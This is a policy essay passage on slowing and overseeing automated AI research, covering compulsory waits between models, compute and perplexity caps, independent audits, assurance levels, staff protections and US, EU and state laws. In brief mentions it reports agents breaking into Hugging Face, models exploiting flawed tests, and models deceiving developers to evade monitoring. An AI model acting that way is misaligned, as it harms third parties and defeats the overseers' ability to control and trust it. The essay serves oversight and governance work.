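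A developer could still finish more than 3.5 models a year, because older models can go on working while a new one waits, and the company could have several projects under way at once. The wait limits the length of a chain in which each model builds the next. It is therefore well suited to slowing recursive self-improvement, but not AI progress in general.

A developer could get around the wait by making many small improvements or by improving the software around an existing model, just as it could with a rule that people approve each new generation. If the wait starts only after training ends, the developer could also put a model to work during training, so a law would have to cover models still in training.

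A waiting period is useful only if someone uses the time. METR took eleven weeks to assess the pace of progress at Anthropic, and Bodkin and colleagues expect a trial of 22 comprehension audits to take about three months. A 90-day wait would be just long enough for such work, but 60 days would be too short, and 14 days far too short. If the wait ended automatically whatever the reviewers found, they would also have no power to stop the model, so it needs to be combined with an approval gate that requires human sign-off on successors.

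### Limits on computing power

Lifland and colleagues (2026) also propose a compulsory lag, and caps on the computing power that companies may use for capabilities research. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, describes a way to impose such caps by dividing up a company's computing power. The government could require the company to use one share to serve outside customers and another for safety research, preferably done in the open. The company could use the rest to build better models. If the share for customers were 100%, the rule would amount to a pause, and any computers that customers didn't need would stand idle.

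Such a cap would have to be strict. In Redwood Research's formula, algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments, with an exponent of 0.45. If researchers' speed stays the same, halving that computing power leaves algorithms improving at 73% of their previous rate. Halving the rate would require a cut of about 79%, or between 63% and 90% with the other exponents that Greenblatt considers plausible. A cap would also slow large training runs, so its effect on overall progress would be greater than these figures suggest.

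An advantage of caps is that governments can adjust them. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a full pause could come too early, before people have the models or knowledge to use the time well. Caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes that can be changed, would let governments slow progress more as the dangerous period approaches. But companies would have a reason to lobby over every adjustment, and a government might not recognise the dangerous period until it had begun.

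It is also unclear whether the US government could impose such a cap today. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog points out that no federal statute explicitly mentions the allocation of computing power, frontier training runs or capability caps, and expects that the government would have to stretch an emergency-powers or wartime-production law.

### OpenAI's limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how to pass it.

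The proposed measure is perplexity. A perplexity of two means that the model's uncertainty about the next fragment of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers could use perplexity to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76.

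Perplexity reflects efficiency gains that counting computing power misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better guide because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A developer that learns to train an equally good model with half the computing power could stay under a compute cap, but the model's perplexity would reveal the gain.

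Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure it on their own private code, so their numbers are not comparable. A limit of 0.75 at one company might correspond to 0.70 or 0.80 at another. A shared test would fix this, but companies would have to keep it out of their training data, since models are better at predicting text they have already seen.

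The more serious objection is that a model can improve a great deal after pretraining. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan expects that companies would do more reinforcement learning if they could not lower their loss further, and warns, "That may be a more dangerous path." Reinforcement learning rewards models for high scores, so it can also teach them to exploit a flawed test.

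Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress a perplexity cap would leave. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap leaves reinforcement learning as the only way to improve models. Companies would then move staff and computers into it, and progress would probably be faster than the estimate implies.

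Of these proposals, the compulsory wait targets recursive self-improvement most precisely and is the simplest to state. A compute cap slows more kinds of progress but has to be severe. Perplexity would be most useful as one of several measurements an overseer uses to decide when to look more closely. None of these proposals would work for long if only one company followed it.

### Rivals, safety work and who benefits

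A company that slows down alone risks losing its place to a less careful one. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each 75-day wait delayed a US developer by the full 75 days, two waits would use up about five months of that lead. The real loss would be smaller, because older models would keep working.

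Leading companies have said they would prefer to slow down together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. These positions are compatible, but they leave each company waiting for an agreement that nobody has made. A law would solve this within one country, because each company would know its domestic rivals faced the same delay.

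A pause is much harder to arrange between countries. Anthropic argues that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and computer chips have many legitimate uses. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, but Anthropic notes that the necessary trust and equipment took decades to build. A pause would also need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

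The proposals differ in how easy they would be to check. Outsiders can sometimes tell when computers are idle, because idle computers use little electricity. A rule that a new model must not do capabilities research for 75 days is much harder to check from outside, because the same model could be doing permitted work on the same machines. A compulsory wait is therefore practical inside a country whose regulators can examine company records, but it is a weak basis for an agreement between countries that don't trust each other.

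Slowing AI research can slow safety research too. When OpenAI tightened its security in August, many Astra workloads stopped until engineers could move them to safer systems, and the company moved safety and alignment work first. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety work. Protecting safety work is sensible, but the boundary between it and other research is unclear. An agent that learns to detect faults in training runs makes models safer and also helps researchers build better ones. If the company's managers decide which work counts as safety research, the exemption could grow until the wait restricts very little.

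Another objection is that the leading companies are writing rules that suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should police itself. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic or OpenAI set the limits, choose the measurements or decide when they have met the limits. It is a less convincing argument against a wait, because Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A small company would not have to wait, and the leader would be the first to lose the use of a better model for its research. Testing and audit requirements are more likely to favour incumbents, because large companies can afford them more easily.

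A slowdown would also hurt everyone else, since people would wait longer for better medicines or software. IFP, a US think tank, replies that deliberately paced automated AI research might still improve models much faster than today, and that spreading existing AI more widely would bring great benefits in the meantime. A compulsory wait would allow this wider use, because a company could sell a new model to customers during the wait without using it to build the next one.

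## Checking a developer's claims from outside

Outsiders need access to a company's records to check that it isn't using a new model for research during a compulsory waiting period. But most rules don't let outsiders examine a model until the company is about to release it.

### Why public release is the wrong trigger

A developer can use a model for research without releasing it. One model can build a second, and the second a third, before customers see any of them. Dean Ball predicts in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the automation of AI research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved unreleased models.

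Suppose a developer finishes a model every 30 days and releases every fourth one. A government that tests models before release would examine about three of the twelve built in a year. If the developer started finishing a model every ten days but kept the same release dates, the government would examine three of 36. The government could block a dangerous model's release, but the developer would still have the model and could keep using it to build the next one.

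The US executive order of June 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Tying access to release works reasonably well for dangers that begin with release, such as customers using a model for cyberattacks. For automated research, a better trigger is when a model first gets permission to change another model's code or training data. The developer's permission records show when this happens, and it happens before the new model can affect a successor.

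### What an outsider needs

An evaluator who only tests finished models can't find out whether anyone checked the work that went into them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bodkin and colleagues point out that it covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but not to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluation could therefore meet the standard without the evaluator learning whether the developer's staff read what their agents produce.

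Outsiders also need records that the developer can't alter. The tamper-evident log that Ginns and colleagues propose, with a copy kept outside the company, would reveal changes to old entries but not work that was never logged. To detect unlogged work, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends compute accounting, which means tracking what a company's computers were doing and looking for gaps.

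Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records show 66 million hours of declared jobs and three million hours of idle time and repairs. The missing three million hours could have run more than 4,000 chips all month, enough for a sizeable training run. The gap may only reflect poor records, but the auditor can ask the company to explain it. Brundage and colleagues warn that compute accounting is technically difficult, and that less thorough audits will have to rely on the company's own account of its computer use.

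Developers should notify evaluators of a major training run while they are still planning it, when the plan is easy to change. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so an evaluator who needed that long and started on the first day of a 60-day run would finish after the run ended. Inspections, however, should come with little notice, because staff who know weeks ahead which records an auditor will ask for have time to tidy them.

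Finally, an evaluator who finds a serious problem has to be able to do something about it. Publishing helps if customers, investors or politicians respond, but they may take months, and some findings would help attackers if published. In those cases the evaluator needs a confidential route to a body that can order the company to stop.

### Four kinds of outside check

Developers' own reports are the easiest source of information to obtain, and outsiders have learned much from them, including most of what is known about how much AI research is automated. But the developer chooses what to measure, and outsiders cannot tell what it left out. Commissioned reviews are better because an outsider sees some of the underlying evidence.

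Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access to its systems and staff. They can watch people make decisions, whereas a visiting reviewer reads the minutes afterwards. They also hear about problems that nobody wrote down. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports an October announcement that six METR staff would receive employee-like access.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the idea of embedded evaluators to nuclear power, where resident inspectors work at the plants. A plant's owner can't remove a nuclear inspector, who works for a regulator, but an AI developer can remove an embedded evaluator, who is there by invitation.

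| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | Who can end the access | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own report | What the company publishes | The company | Public criticism |
| Commissioned review | The documents, models and staff that the agreement covers | The company, once the agreement ends | Publication, within the agreed limits |
| Embedded evaluator | Daily work, including on unreleased models | The company, unless a contract or law prevents it | An early warning to managers, and publication within the agreed limits |
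| Government inspector | Whatever the law lets the inspector demand | Lawmakers or a court | A fine or an order to stop, if the law allows it |

### What each level of assurance can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which express how much confidence an audit justifies. They differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, while at AAL-4 they assume that it may be actively trying to deceive them.

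Auditors get more access at each level. AAL-1 access is mostly black-box, meaning auditors send a model inputs and study its outputs. AAL-2 adds grey-box access to some of the model's inner workings, along with samples of training logs, decision records and interviews across several departments. At AAL-3, auditors have white-box access to every model and may examine any system or decision. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, checks on the chips and several audit teams that work independently of one another.

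Suppose a developer says that no model has ever started work on a successor without a person's approval. The levels would give very different answers:

| Level | Length and rough cost | Could auditors confirm the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | No. They could confirm that the company has such a rule |
| AAL-2 | Several months, $1 million or more | Only for the models whose records they sampled |
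| AAL-3 | Several years, possibly several million dollars a year | Mostly. They would detect most concealment and most large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, possibly several million dollars a year | Yes, unless the company used an evasion technique that nobody had foreseen |

Brundage and colleagues call these cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

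AAL-1 is a poor fit for automated research because it mainly concerns one system, and Brundage and colleagues say it provides little confidence about how a company manages internal deployments. METR's assessment of Anthropic was closer to AAL-2, although METR could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

Rapid AI development makes these checks harder. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a company builds a model every ten days, a three-month audit of one model ends about nine models later. Brundage and colleagues suggest that certificates should lapse automatically when something important changes, such as the model version or its safeguards. On a ten-day cycle, a certificate for an individual model would expire soon after it was issued.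 Auditors would do better to examine whatever stays in place from one model to the next, such as the approval gates, monitors and logs, and to check continuously that the company still uses them.

A certificate can also sound more impressive than it is. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These audits check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand the work.

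### Redaction

Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment because the removed information could help other developers speed up, which is a legitimate concern. But a company with the right to redact could also remove embarrassing facts, and readers cannot tell which kind of information is missing.

Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted version of the audit report and giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive the full report and could inspect the audit itself. This solves most of the problem if the oversight body is independent and has people who can understand the material. Sending the full report only to the board would not help much, since the board can already ask for the information.

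California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish in order to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer's agreement with an evaluator could include the same terms, and could allow redactions of facts but not of conclusions. The evaluator could also say whether the redacted evidence made the company look better or worse, which would reveal little about the company's methods.

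A company's veto over the whole report is worse than a right to redact parts of it, because the public may never learn that the report existed. Evaluators could guard against this by announcing each review before it starts, along with its questions and expected date. A company that then blocked publication would at least have to explain why.

### Depending on the developer

Evaluators can depend on developers for the capacity to analyse evidence, as well as for access to it. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts to study, often millions of tokens long (a token is a short fragment of text), and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had used. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used AI to analyse this material and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for more capacity. OpenAI raised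 the limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, then to 400 million.

If the limit were the only constraint, analysis that takes a day at the final limit would take ten days at the original one. OpenAI agreed to METR's requests, but a developer that wanted a shallow investigation could have refused them without hiding any documents. The analysis used roughly $400,000 in model access, as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost. An evaluator should therefore agree on computing capacity with the developer before starting work. It should also run some of the analysis on another provider's models to avoid shared blind spots.

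An evaluator's wish to be invited back is harder to deal with, because even one that takes no payment could lose its access after a harsh report. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 can't address this pressure, and finds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Anthropic's job offer to a member of METR's team shows that this is a practical concern.

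In the earlier essay, Bak-Coleman describes how people move between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund much of this work. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before co-founding Guidelight, one of the Forum's members. These connections don't prove that any evaluation was biased, and the critics would have a stronger case if they could point to findings that an evaluator softened. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence against bias. But readers who can't see the evidence behind a report have to judge the people who wrote it, so these ties make even an honest evaluator less credible.

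Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. For example, every developer could pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to hire and assign auditors. A legal right of access would help even more, because evaluators would no longer need the developer's goodwill. Without that right, auditors can still treat an unjustified refusal of access as evidence against the company and say so in their report, as financial auditors may do.

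### The shortage of auditors

Strict independence rules exclude many of the people best able to audit AI developers. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Irwin, says that "the AI universe is a very small one" and that few people in it can answer the technical and governance questions an audit raises. Illinois passed an audit requirement in July 2026. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presents the argument that the law depends on a profession that doesn't exist yet.

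Outside reviews would need fairly few people, by a rough estimate. A bill in Massachusetts would require yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Together, these come to around four reviews a year for a company with one leading model, or 20 for five such companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks. At that rate, 20 reviews would keep about twelve people busy for a year.

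Adding 90 comprehension audits a quarter at each company would take about 40 more people. Companies with several leading models would need more reviews, and continuous audits at AAL-3 would need even more staff. The total is still likely to be in the hundreds at most, and a government could pay to train that many people.

Pay and experience are the larger obstacles, since anyone who knows how leading developers train models can earn far more by working for one. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties. Representative Sara Jacobs described another compromise to Irwin, in which the government would do some of the work until there are enough private auditors.

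### Whether staff can speak to evaluators

Interviews are useful only if people feel free to answer. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

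The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure advanced AI can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

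The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who share its secrets, but someone who works closely with an evaluator could also easily break a vague rule without meaning to. Either way, the effect on later evaluations may be much the same. An engineer who has heard about the dismissals has a reason to answer only the question asked, and an evaluator will rarely know what the engineer decided not to mention.

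Developers could reduce this fear by agreeing with the evaluator in writing, before the work starts, on what staff may discuss. The evaluator should choose whom to interview and should meet them without a manager present. If the company later wanted to dismiss someone who had worked closely with the evaluator, an outside body could examine the case first. This review would also protect the company when it had a good reason for the dismissal, because people would have more grounds to believe it.

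The law gives staff only partial protection. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who manage the most serious safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Private evaluators aren't on that list, so a researcher has clearer protection when taking a concern to the attorney general than to an evaluator such as METR, whose staff are far more likely to understand it. Lawmakers could fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list.

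### What the law covers

Most existing rules focus on what companies publish. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus across US states and other countries that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the same feature in three state bills, including the one that became SB 53.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is unusual in explicitly covering developers' internal use of their models. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the incidents covered by the California and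 New York laws include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring.

These duties are useful, but no state official inspects the company, and the law doesn't let the state stop a project. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a very capable model could fall below that threshold if it were trained more efficiently.

The EU AI Act is less clear about internal use. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble says that the Act's obligations should always apply to the most capable general-purpose models, but whether this covers a model that a company uses only for its own research is open to argument. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, so the Commission may hear about the model before training ends.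 The Commission can also demand documents, test models, require safeguards, and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. None of these powers clearly lets the Commission stop a company in California from using an unreleased model to build another.

The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to run lighter tests at chosen points during development. They have to give the EU's AI Office a full report only when they put the model on the market, and by then they may have been using it for research for months.

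Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted. By 31 December, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

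None of these dated commitments mentions internal use. Stan also points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first report in 2028 and still have met every deadline. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, but the question is fair. Brundage and colleagues would answer it with a non-profit body that sets standards for auditors and can revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for US financial auditors.

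*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

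Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act both rely on private bodies, called independent verification organisations, rather than government testers to check companies' compliance. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, as letting the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

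| Text | Status | Internal use | See | Approve | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | Covered explicitly | Company summaries and incident reports | No | No |
| Illinois audit law | Law | Only where the company's own promises cover it | A private auditor | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Law, with a voluntary code | Unclear | Documents and tests by the Commission | No | Can remove a model from the EU market |
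| White House accord | Voluntary | Not mentioned in the dated commitments | An auditor the company hires | No | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Tests come before internal deployment | Government evaluators inside the company | Models must meet government standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval is tied to release | Independent verifiers | Yes, before release | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Not the trigger for any approval | Independent verifiers | No | Yes |

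An audit against a company's own promises, as in Illinois, is only as strict as those promises, so a company could improve its audit results by promising less. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so an auditor in Illinois could no longer fault it for failing to pause.

The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. In that time, a developer with a 30-day cycle could build 18 generations of models, and one with a ten-day cycle could build more than 50. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but until the other measures took effect, there would be no evaluators inside the company to report a dangerous project. It would make more sense to bring in the evaluators first, because they need less rule-making than safety standards do.

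### Private auditors or a regulator

Supporters of light rules argue that AI changes too fast for detailed regulation. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, says that writing perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work. Freedman prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

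Irwin adds two practical arguments for private auditors. Many people who favour them expect government to move too slowly and politics to interfere with an agency's staff and budget. They also have a precedent in financial auditing, where private firms audit public companies under the supervision of a non-profit board. The US drug regulator, by contrast, frustrates companies with long waits for approval. An AI regulator that took six months over each decision would either delay the whole industry or, more likely, come under pressure to approve models without enough scrutiny.

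If companies choose and pay their own auditors, lenient auditors may get more work. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, acknowledge that this arrangement has caused repeated problems in other industries. And a private auditor can report a dangerous project but has no authority to stop it.

The case for a regulator starts from that lack of authority. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally. It argues that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow.

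The companies' own proposals partly support this view. Anthropic has called for outside testing and government power to block risky training. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges that a draft bill the company circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, and would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

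The number of companies matters too. No single agency could audit the finances of thousands of public companies. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, and suggests that the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. It also warns that a requirement for government approval will be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

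A law could combine private auditors with a regulator, since the case for auditors rests largely on their skills and the case for a regulator mainly on its power to act on what they find. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal by Hadfield and Clark under which governments would license private regulators and require developers to submit to them. The government could also assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and receive their reports unredacted. The auditors would then have little to gain from pleasing the company, and the regulator could halt a project without first having to hire all the experts needed to assess it. The regulator would still need some experts of its own, because officials who can't follow an auditor's report would be approving it without proper scrutiny, as a hurried engineer does with an agent's code.
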